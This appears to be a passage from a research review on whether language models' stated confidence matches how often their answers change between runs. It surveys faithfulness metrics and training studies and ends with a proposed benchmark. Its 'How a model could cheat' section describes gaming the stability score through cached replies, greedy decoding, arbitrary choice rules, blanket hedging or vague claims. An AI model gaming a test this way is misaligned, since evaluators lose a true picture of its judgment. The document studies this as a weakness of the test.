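A forecast is harder to classify because it already contains a probability. "There is a 70 per cent chance that the ceasefire will hold" expresses doubt about the ceasefire. "I am sure it is 70 per cent" adds that another attempt at the estimate would give much the same number. The probability and the confidence in it can vary independently. We can be sure that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, while a hurried forecast of 95 per cent may deserve little trust. If a model's forecasts for the ceasefire range from 40 to 90 per cent between runs, "I am sure it is 70 per cent" is misleading, even though 70 may be a sensible average.

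Whether a second forecast agrees with the first depends on the margin allowed. Suppose repeated forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, about the same as AuditForecast's. A second run would land within 10 points of the first about 92 per cent of the time, but within 5 points only about 62 per cent. "I am sure it is roughly 70" would therefore be fair if "roughly" means within 10 points, but overstated if it means within 5.

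### The gap in a single reply

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that most later work uses. The measure splits a reply into assertions and gives each one two scores from 0 to 1.

The first score is decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to the assertion based only on the reply's wording. A judge model estimates it. People interpret expressions of likelihood fairly consistently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier surveys into a list of 115 expressions and their values, in which "impossible" is 0, "tossup" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99.

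The second score is intrinsic confidence. The researchers put the same question to the model another 20 times and count the answers that contradict the assertion:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (fresh answers that contradict the assertion / all fresh answers)

Despite its name, this score only describes how the model's answers vary, not whether they are right.

Suppose a model answers the same question in ten runs and says "definitely" every time, but names X in five runs, Y in three and Z in two. A reply that names X has a decisiveness of about 0.95, but half of the runs contradict it, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.5 and the gap is 0.45. The gap is 0.65 for a reply that names Y and 0.75 for one that names Z. For a user who receives one of the ten replies at random, the expected gap is 0.57. A reply of "It's a toss-up, but I'd pick X" would have had a gap close to zero.

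Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, apply the same idea to replies with N assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × sum over all assertions of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

The reply that names X scores 0.55. Needless hedging lowers the score just as unjustified certainty does.

The two papers treat omissions differently, which matters for long advice. Suppose a reply recommends the job in Berlin and mentions the good local schools. Of 20 fresh replies, eight also praise the schools and twelve don't mention them. None of them contradicts the claim about schools, so the 2024 formula gives it an intrinsic confidence of 1. *MetaFaith* counts each reply that omits the schools as half a disagreement, which gives 1 − (12 × 0.5)/20, or 0.7.

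Intrinsic confidence also depends on the strength of the claim. If a model recommends Adelaide in seven runs and Perth in three, "Adelaide is the best city for you" has an intrinsic confidence of 0.7. The weaker claim "Adelaide would suit you" may have an intrinsic confidence of 1, because recommending Perth doesn't contradict it.

The formula would penalise a perfectly stable model if it were applied carelessly to forecasts. Suppose every run gives the ceasefire a 70 per cent chance of holding. If the judge model treats "the ceasefire will hold" as the assertion, the assertion's decisiveness is 0.7. Its intrinsic confidence is 1 because no run predicts the opposite, so the gap is 0.3. The assertion tested should instead be the probability itself, with a stated margin.

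### Why 0.5 is the usual baseline

A simple average overstates the faithfulness of any model whose answers rarely change. If a model always sounds completely sure, its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence, which may be high on easy questions. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort replies into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

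A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, so its cMFG is about 0.5. Researchers treat this as the score of a model whose wording gives no information about stability.

However, a model can score well above 0.5 with wording that is just as uninformative. If every reply has the same decisiveness d, and intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap is (d² + (1 − d)²)/2:

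| Decisiveness of every reply | Average gap | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A model that answered everything in the same moderately decisive tone would score 0.75, even though readers couldn't use its tone to tell stable answers from unstable ones. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 are therefore not enough to establish that a model's wording follows its stability. Establishing this also requires checking whether decisiveness and intrinsic confidence rise and fall together.

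### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models that are now obsolete (three sizes of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo) on factual questions, many about obscure people and things. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, although their intrinsic confidence on the obscure questions averaged 0.8 at best. Their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but the hedges were poorly placed. Decisiveness correlated only weakly with intrinsic confidence, even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

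*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including science, mathematics and common sense. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. When they were asked to express uncertainty, using whichever of several simple requests worked best for each set, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, how sure the model sounded on average did not clearly correlate with how stable its answers were.

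These figures depend on the judge model's ratings of decisiveness, which vary in quality. *MetaFaith* compared the 2024 rating method with human ratings of 300 short answers and found a correlation of only 0.21. Its own method reached 0.67. *MetaFaith* also generated the fresh answers by beam search, which looks for the most probable replies instead of drawing them at random, so they are not a fair sample of what users would see.

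*MetaFaith* is also the name of the team's remedy, a set of prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten versions. To see which ingredient mattered, the team also tried prompts with only the hedging part. These are the scores on the obscure factual questions:

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging part only | Full prompt |
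|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

At least half of the gain came from the hedging part, and the claim about self-awareness added 0.03 to 0.07. Human readers preferred the new replies to those from a simple request in 83 per cent of comparisons. But no score in the table exceeds 0.75, so the models may have improved partly by softening their tone in all their replies.

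*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) puts the typical score of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) reports 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with *MetaFaith* prompts.

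The June scores use a revised measure that averages only over the levels of intrinsic confidence that a model shows. This avoids nearly empty bands, but 0.5 is no longer the baseline. If all of a model's answers had an intrinsic confidence between 0.6 and 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 would score 0.9. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.91 on competition mathematics by this measure. Its average decisiveness was 0.97, and its average confidence, estimated from its hidden states, was 0.94. The model could reach such a score if both were near the maximum on every answer.

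### A private code for hedges

Models might use hedges consistently but not as people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever 90 per cent of its runs agreed, and "probably" whenever 60 per cent did, a reader who learned this pattern could still tell which answers were more stable.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such codes in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contained it. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the value of "I think" would be 0.7. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate expression and ignored any expression that appeared fewer than ten times.

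They then used these values to predict the intrinsic confidence of new sentences, first on the same set of questions and then on different sets. The table shows the average error of these predictions for five of the models. The relative spread is the standard deviation of the expressions' values divided by their average, and the last column shows how well the ranking of expressions on one set matched the ranking on another (1 is a perfect match):

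| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Relative spread | Match of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, but also the smallest spread. If its expressions had an average value of 0.8, a relative spread of 0.08 would put a typical expression only about 0.06 from the average. Predicting 0.8 for every sentence would then work nearly as well as knowing which hedge the model had used.

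The high matches in the last column also come largely from the easy distinction between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the match fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Most of the models therefore make this distinction fairly reliably but don't rank their hedges consistently. The value of an expression also tended to be higher on sets that the model found easier, so a reader would need to interpret the same expression differently for each subject.

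*MetaFaith*-style prompts made the hedges even less distinct. The relative spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it also fell for both Qwen models Liu and Cohan tested. This fits the suspicion that such prompts raise scores partly by making all answers sound more tentative.

### Hesitation in reasoning models

A reasoning model's working often contains doubts and corrections. Gani and colleagues tested whether these show where its conclusions are unstable, using open-weight models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They took the text up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step. They worked step by step because two runs rarely go through the same steps, which makes whole passages of reasoning hard to compare.

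Decisiveness correlated weakly with this kind of stability, with rank correlations of 0.10 across whole passages and 0.16 across single steps. It correlated more strongly with token probabilities (0.63 and 0.45). Text that sounded sure therefore tended to have predictable next tokens, but its content was only slightly more likely to recur. The test holds all earlier steps fixed, so it doesn't measure divergence at the start of a reply, which can matter most.

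*MetaFaith*-style prompts hardly changed these models' average scores. The mismatch also wasn't always overconfidence. On legal questions, QwQ-32B's average decisiveness was 0.62, while 81 per cent of its continuations agreed with the original step.

### Training models to report their own agreement

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state in a single reply a confidence that reflected how often it would be correct across ten sampled answers. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 per cent of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a percentage, from 5 for none to 95 for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by that percentage.

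The experiment failed under Cacioli's preregistered plan. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right. The target confidence was 95 per cent for 963 of the remaining 1,107 questions, and the model learned to claim high confidence almost every time. Its stated confidence barely separated right from wrong answers before training (an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance) and did slightly worse afterwards (0.51).

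Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages stayed at 0.50. The successful model almost always stated a confidence of either 5 or 95 per cent. It was right 22 per cent of the time when it stated 5 and 77 per cent when it stated 95, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones but was too extreme. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57 to 50 per cent. Because Cacioli changed the method after seeing it fail, the result needs replication.

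The targets were also based on how often Gemma's answers were correct, not how often they matched. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its intrinsic confidence was 100 per cent, but the target was 5 per cent. The training therefore taught Gemma to predict its accuracy, which differs from its stability whenever it repeats a mistake.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to give each sentence a confidence score, rewarding scores close to the sentence's agreement with other sampled replies. The training also rewarded correct answers. The models had to predict how closely their scores would match the measured agreement, and replies with above-average confidence scores counted for more in training if that prediction was accurate.

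With ordinary rewards, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen 0.51. With the extra weighting, Llama scored 0.84 and Qwen 0.83. Both reached at least 0.81 on each of ten sets of questions, including mathematics, although they had trained on only 2,000 factual questions. A uniform tone can't easily explain this, because on the factual questions the models' numbers matched the sampled agreement at both low and high levels.

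The size of the improvement over the untrained models is less certain. The paper gives Llama a score of 0.60 before training, but its ten results for the untrained model are identical to those that *MetaFaith* reported in 2025 with the older measure. The scores from before and after training therefore may not be comparable. The comparison between the two kinds of training doesn't depend on those older figures.

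A second model can rewrite the replies with hedges that match the numbers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this, the scores were 0.82 and 0.83. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a simpler method, which trains a model on answers whose hedges match how often its sampled answers agree. OLMo2 13B scored 0.78 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.80 with a different list of hedges.

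*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes leaving the model unchanged and editing its replies instead. The edited wording can only be as good as the confidence estimate behind it, and the most robust estimate in that paper came from repeated sampling. A service that uses this estimate must run the model several times for each properly hedged reply.

### Why wording and stability come apart

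One explanation is that training favours confident prose. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that models first learn from internet text that seldom expresses doubt. Later training to follow instructions and suit human preferences tends to make them even more overconfident. Companies may have little reason to counter this if users prefer decisive answers.

Later training can't be the only cause, though. In the *MetaFaith* tests, versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had not gone through it scored 0.45 and 0.47 without special instructions, while the finished models scored 0.51 and 0.52. *MetaFaith* also tested Tulu 3 8B after each of three stages of later training. With the best prompts, its score rose from 0.52 to 0.53 and then 0.55. Without them, it went from 0.40 to 0.38. Later training may make a model better at following a request to hedge without making it hedge unprompted.

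Training can also make a model sound less sure without lowering its estimated confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long passages of reasoning from another model. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 in the original to 0.46 in the trained version, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained version seems to have copied the hesitant style of its training text.

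A second explanation is that the model contains useful information that doesn't affect what it says. Before any training, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while a simple classifier using its hidden states reached 0.84 at the best position. Cacioli also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence run in unrelated directions. These findings concern whether an answer is right, so they are only indirect evidence about stability. But the two 8-billion-parameter models that learned to report their own agreement must have had some usable information about it, and ordinary training had done little to make them express it.

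A third possible explanation is that a reply's tone reflects only the reasoning the model wrote in that run. In the earlier interest-rate example, "no" was 90 per cent likely after a paragraph about inflation but only 58.5 per cent likely overall. A reply that sounded 90 per cent sure would be overconfident, because it would not account for the paragraph about unemployment that the model could have written instead. One way to test this would be to ask a model how sure it is before it starts to reason and again afterwards.

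### Verdicts, recommendations and forecasts

Almost all the evidence on decisiveness comes from questions with an answer key, and much of it from short factual ones. Yona, Aharoni and Geva excluded questions with more than one right answer. The legal and "soft reasoning" questions that Gani and colleagues used are closer to open-ended judgment, but they also have official answers.

Yorke's reruns of Arena-Hard come close to testing whether stated conviction predicts the stability of verdicts. GPT-4.1's strong preferences changed much less often than its ties, so stated strength was a useful guide to stability in those reruns. But GPT-4.1 had to choose from a fixed scale. Someone who asks for career advice gets one reply in free prose, in which the model doesn't have to say how strong its conviction is.

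The existing formula could test recommendations, provided that the judge model distinguishes "the best choice" from "a good choice". The experiments on repeated forecasts measured stability, as how far the probabilities moved, but not conviction. To measure conviction, a researcher could ask the model for its probability and the range in which it expects a fresh run to fall. If it answered "70 per cent, and between 65 and 75 if you asked again", and half of the fresh runs fell outside that range, its conviction would exceed its stability, whether or not the ceasefire held.

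## Are high conviction and high variance together a separate failure?

Suppose a model tells someone to take the job in Berlin, then tells them to refuse it in a new conversation with the same facts, and sounds certain both times. Something seems to be wrong with the model, but it may only be ordinary overconfidence. The case for treating it as a failure of its own has four premises:

1. Incompatible judgments based on the same information cannot all deserve high conviction.
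2. A user usually sees one run and relies on how sure it sounds.
3. Accuracy, calibration and spread, each taken alone, can miss the fault.
4. Measuring the fault is worth the cost.

### Can the same evidence justify opposite conclusions?

Philosophers disagree about premise 1. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the view that a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Jurors may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same testimony, and palaeontologists may reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. The opposing view, Uniqueness, is that any body of evidence allows only one rational response. Schoenfield objects that Uniqueness requires implausible precision, because observing some exact number of black ravens would make it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while observing one fewer would not.

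On Schoenfield's version of permissivism, rational belief depends on a person's epistemic standards, or how they weigh evidence. Two jurors with different reasonable standards may reach opposite conclusions and both deserve their confidence, but no single set of standards supports both conclusions. Two runs of the same model have the same weights and prompt, so if the standards belong to the model, at least one of two contradictory runs has failed to apply them.

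A permissivist could reply that each run gets its own standards from its early tokens, as when an answer about interest rates happens to start with inflation. This reply faces an objection that Roger White raised against permissivism in 2005. White imagines two pills, one that makes people believe a claim and one that makes them deny it. If both beliefs are rational, he asks, why study the evidence instead of taking a pill at random? Schoenfield responds that people expect their own standards to lead them to the truth, so they have a reason to use those standards instead of taking a pill. A user has no similar reason to trust one run's standards over another's, because each run got its standards by chance.

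Some permissivists go further. Jackson (2019), in *A Defense of Intrapersonal Belief Permissivism*, argues that the same evidence can leave even one person with several rational options. Jackson's draft chapter *The Case for Epistemic Options* (2026) gives the example of a start-up with fast growth and strong founders, but also a crowded market, no profits and advisers who disagree. Jackson thinks an investor could rationally believe that it will succeed, believe that it will fail, or withhold judgment. Jackson expects such cases to be common in predictions about elections and technology, but acknowledges that most philosophers, including many permissivists, reject the idea. Even if Jackson is right, evidence mixed enough to permit either belief about the start-up seems too mixed to justify being 95 per cent sure of one.

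A thought experiment by the philosophers Titelbaum and Kopec is a bigger problem for premise 1. Ten people in a room have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning. On every question, nine reach the true conclusion and one reaches the opposite, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is right 90 per cent of the time, so each can reasonably be 90 per cent sure, including the one who is wrong. Two incompatible judgments can therefore both deserve high conviction.

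This changes if two of them compare their answers. Suppose Maria asks a random person in the room, who disagrees with her. If Maria is in the majority, the chance of picking the only dissenter was 1 in 9. If Maria is the dissenter, everyone else was certain to disagree. By Bayes' theorem:

P(Maria is right, given the disagreement) = (0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5

Maria should now suspend judgment. If the other person had agreed, she could have been certain, because a lone dissenter has nobody to agree with.

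The ten people can all be justified in being 90 per cent sure only because dissent is rare. If they split five to five, at most half of them are right, so they can't all be justified in being that sure. Premise 1 therefore needs to be weaker. High conviction can be justified despite occasional contradictions, but not frequent ones. Someone in the room may not know how often the others disagree, but a model's developer can find out by running the model repeatedly.

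### Relying on one confident reply

Several experiments support premise 2. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system that showed how confident it was. They accepted high-confidence advice more often, even when it was wrong. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20 per cent and badly calibrated ones by only 2 per cent, partly because people also rejected good advice when its confidence score was low.

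Wording can have a similar effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging only an AI partner's mistaken statements reduced people's acceptance of them from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. People also read plain statements without hedges as confident, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

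AI advice also seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one comparison in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice suspended judgment 36 per cent of the time, while people who could consult an AI almost never did. In another comparison, AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence.

One objection to premise 2 is that users can check what they read. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Tone may therefore matter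 less than premise 2 assumes, because people who trust every reply don't need a confident one to persuade them. But this finding also means that people don't reliably check the answers that most need checking.

Users might also learn from experience which assistants to trust, but only if they find out whether the advice was good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant's past helpfulness had no effect on how much it persuaded people who received no feedback. Someone who takes the job in Berlin never learns how the job in Madrid would have turned out, so they get little useful feedback on the advice.

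People seem to become more careful when they can see an inconsistency. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. With run-to-run instability, the contradiction is between two replies, and the user usually sees only one.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. Premise 2 is plausible for career or medical advice, but the evidence is weaker there.

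### Two models that always state 80 per cent

A comparison of two hypothetical models can test premise 3. Both answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, always with a stated confidence of 80 per cent. The fixed model is right on the same 80 questions in every run and wrong on the other 20. The varying model has an 80 per cent chance of being right on each question in each run.

| | Fixed model | Varying model |
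|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chance that two runs agree | 100% | 68% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five runs | 80% | 94% |

The chance that two runs of the varying model agree is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score do not distinguish the models, so stability is a separate property. Stability matters in practice because voting helps only the varying model.

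However, the example doesn't show a fault in the varying model, which reports 80 per cent confidence and gives its usual answer 80 per cent of the time. The fixed model does worse by the faithfulness formula. It always gives the same answer, so its intrinsic confidence is 1 and its gap is always 0.2. The varying model has no gap when it gives its usual answer and a gap of 0.6 when it gives the other one, for an average of 0.12. The fixed model's "80 per cent" is a good estimate of its chance of being right, but a poor estimate of its chance of repeating its answer. A test should therefore measure the model's estimates of these two probabilities separately.

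Measuring spread alone isn't enough either. If, across repeated runs, two models each split six to four on whether to accept a job, they have the same spread, even if one model's answers describe the choice as close and the other's sound certain.

Researchers can measure accuracy, calibration and average spread and still miss the fault. Suppose two more models are always right on 80 questions and answer the other 20 at random. A discerning model gives 100 per cent confidence on the first group and 50 per cent on the second, while a uniform model gives 90 per cent on every question. Both are right 90 per cent of the time, perfectly calibrated and equally variable. But the uniform model gives 90 per cent confidence on 20 answers that have an even chance of changing in the next run. Yona, Geva and Matias similarly point out that a model that always gives 60 per cent confidence and is right 60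 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Premise 3 therefore holds for the three measures it names, but other measures can detect the uniform model's fault if there is an answer key. The uniform model's Brier score, for example, is 0.09, worse than the discerning model's 0.05.

### Is it just overconfidence?

This leads to the best argument against a separate failure. If only one answer to a question can be right, accuracy can't exceed the agreement share, as in the earlier example of ten runs that split six to four on whether a contract covers a loss. Let c be the average stated conviction, a the accuracy and s the agreement share. Then:

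a ≤ s, so c − a ≥ c − s

If every reply about the contract expressed 90 per cent confidence, the model would be overconfident by at least 30 percentage points. On this view, high conviction combined with high variance is ordinary overconfidence and doesn't need a separate term.

The argument is correct for such questions, but measuring overconfidence usually requires an answer key. Without one, comparing conviction with the agreement share still gives a minimum level of overconfidence. Purushothama and colleagues gave models insurance disputes that had no official answers, each in nine wordings. GPT-4's most common verdict accounted for 82 per cent of its verdicts on average, so at most 82 per cent of them could have been right. For the large Llama model, the limit was 71 per cent. If either model had claimed to be 95 per cent sure on average, we would know it was overconfident.

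The test gives only a minimum estimate of overconfidence, because a model that is certain of the same wrong answer in every run has an agreement share of 1. Small samples also inflate the agreement share, so the test may miss overconfidence when there are few runs. If a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, for example, the more common answer in ten runs will account for 62 per cent of them on average.

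The flip rate avoids this problem and requires only two runs per question. If the possible answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two runs agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is at least the square of the largest share. If f is the flip rate, then:

accuracy ≤ agreement share ≤ √(1 − f)

The same limit holds for averages over many questions. In Yorke's reruns of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1's outcomes changed on 21.2 per cent of prompts. If each prompt has only one right outcome, at most 89 per cent of the outcomes could have been right on average.

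The formula also gives the highest flip rate at which a given average conviction could still be justified. The limit is slightly stricter for questions with two options:

| Average conviction | Highest flip rate, two options | Highest flip rate, any number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 51% |
| 80% | 32% | 36% |
| 90% | 18% | 19% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% | 2% |

The varying model in the earlier example is exactly at the limit for two options, with a conviction of 80 per cent and a flip rate of 32 per cent. A higher flip rate would prove that the model was overconfident, though a lower one would not prove that its confidence was justified.

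### When several answers are good

The limit does not hold when more than one answer can be right, as with the two equally good restaurants. High conviction in "You'll eat well there" is justified in every run, whichever restaurant the model recommends, so high conviction and high variance together are not always a failure.

The limit applies again if each reply calls its choice "clearly the best restaurant in town", because those claims can't all be true. Advice often depends on unstated assumptions about what the user wants. "Take the Berlin job if salary matters most" and "take the Madrid job if you want to live near your parents" are compatible, but they contradict each other if the model leaves out the conditions.

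A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of "70 per cent" was right, so researchers can instead check whether answers from new runs fall within the range that the model predicts.

Some questions may have no right answer, such as which of two very different lives would be better. For these questions, overconfidence about the truth is hard to define. But Yona, Geva and Matias propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. In that sense, a model that sounds certain of an answer it reverses half the time misinforms the user about itself, even if neither answer is wrong. This is the best argument for treating high conviction and high variance together as a separate failure, but it depends on users understanding confidence this way. Someone who reads "I'm confident you should take the job" probably thinks the confidence is about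 the job, not about the model's next reply.

### Is it worth measuring?

A developer might reasonably prefer to spend the money on making the model more accurate. Warning users about unstable answers may also do harm. In a second version of the experiment on hedging mistaken statements, the AI's own uncertainty determined which statements to hedge, and 69 per cent of the statements it hedged were mistaken. Acceptance of these mistaken statements fell from 57 to 41 per cent, which was not statistically significant, but acceptance of the correct statements it hedged fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

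Other ways of making people more cautious have had similar problems. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three with 400 people on logic questions and numerical estimates. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad.

This is a good argument against adding hedges carelessly, but developers can use the measurements in other ways. They could combine several runs, have an agent research the points on which the runs disagree, or show the user two conflicting replies. Refusing to answer whenever the model is uncertain can be worse than hedging. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that was wrong 25 per cent of the time and whose confidence only moderately separated right answers from wrong ones. Withholding enough uncertain answers to reduce its error rate to 5 per cent also discarded 52 per cent of its correct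 answers.

The measurement is cheap for a developer. At the late-2025 prices for Claude Opus 4.5 given earlier, 2,400 short replies would cost about $23, or about $306 with long reasoning. Premise 4 is therefore easy to accept for models that advise many people, but less convincing for an individual user with a single question.

### How a model could cheat

A developer seeking a good score could make a model more stable without improving its judgment. The developer could store the model's first reply to each question and return it every time, or use greedy decoding, which hides the other answers the model might have given. The model could also learn an arbitrary rule, such as always choosing the first option. Rewording the question and reordering the options would expose these tricks, but would miss a rule such as choosing the city whose name comes first in the alphabet. Questions with an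 answer key can reveal some arbitrary rules, because a model that follows them should often be wrong.

Hedging everything would also reduce the gap between conviction and stability. Models already seem prone to hesitation that carries little information. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found about twice as many markers of "performed" hesitancy in language models' texts as in those by human experts or non-experts. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model might learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, without detecting its own uncertainty.

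A model could also make claims too vague for another run to contradict, such as "both jobs have their merits". Yona, Aharoni and Geva told models to answer less specifically when they were uncertain, and the models' faithfulness scores hardly changed. But training a model to reduce the gap could encourage vagueness much more strongly than an instruction does. A test should therefore require a definite choice and count refusals separately.

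### A proposed test

A practical test could use 200 questions in four groups of 50: verdicts with two options, recommendations from a fixed list, forecasts of events due within three months, and choices with a known right answer. Every run would receive the same documents, so agents that search for their own information would need a separate test.

Each question would have six wordings, with the options in different orders, and human readers would confirm that all six mean the same thing. Two runs of each wording would give 12 runs per question and 2,400 in total. The flip rate between two runs of the same wording is the noise floor. If it is 8 per cent and the flip rate between different wordings is 20 per cent, the wording adds about 12 percentage points.

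The model would first reply in ordinary prose, as it would to a user. A judge model would extract the conclusion and rate how sure the reply sounds, without seeing the other runs. It would judge a sample of replies twice so that its own noise could be measured. In the same conversation, the model would then estimate how likely its conclusion is to be right and how likely a fresh run is to reach it. For forecasts, the second estimate would be a range that should contain 90 per cent of fresh forecasts.

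The answers to the first question may vary too little to be useful. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was mostly between 83 and 99, even on wrong answers, so their confidence could not be used to sort questions. Nobody knows whether asking about a fresh run would work better, so it makes sense to record the tone of the prose as well.

No single score would be enough, because each can look good for a bad reason. The results should include at least these figures:

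| Figure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Flip rate with the same wording, and with different wordings | Unstable answers |
| Average conviction minus average agreement share, where only one answer can be right | Overconfidence, without an answer key |
| Flip rate between replies that both claim at least 90% confidence | Certainty about unstable answers |
| Correlation between conviction and agreement | Uniform or random hedging |
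| Accuracy on the questions with a key | Stable but wrong answers |
| Share of fresh forecasts outside the stated range | False precision |
| Share of refusals and of replies without a clear choice | Avoiding the question |

The most direct measure of the suspected failure is the flip rate between two replies that both claim at least 90 per cent confidence. If only one answer can be right, a rate above 19 per cent means the model is overconfident. Once the outcomes of the forecasts are known, Brier scores would show whether the more stable models are also more accurate.

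A second experiment could test premise 2 on open-ended advice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly gave explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not they contained an error. Researchers could do the same with career advice and offer each participant a free second reply. If people who read the confident version asked for the second reply less often, even when the model's advice was unstable, the confident tone would be making them less likely to discover the instability.
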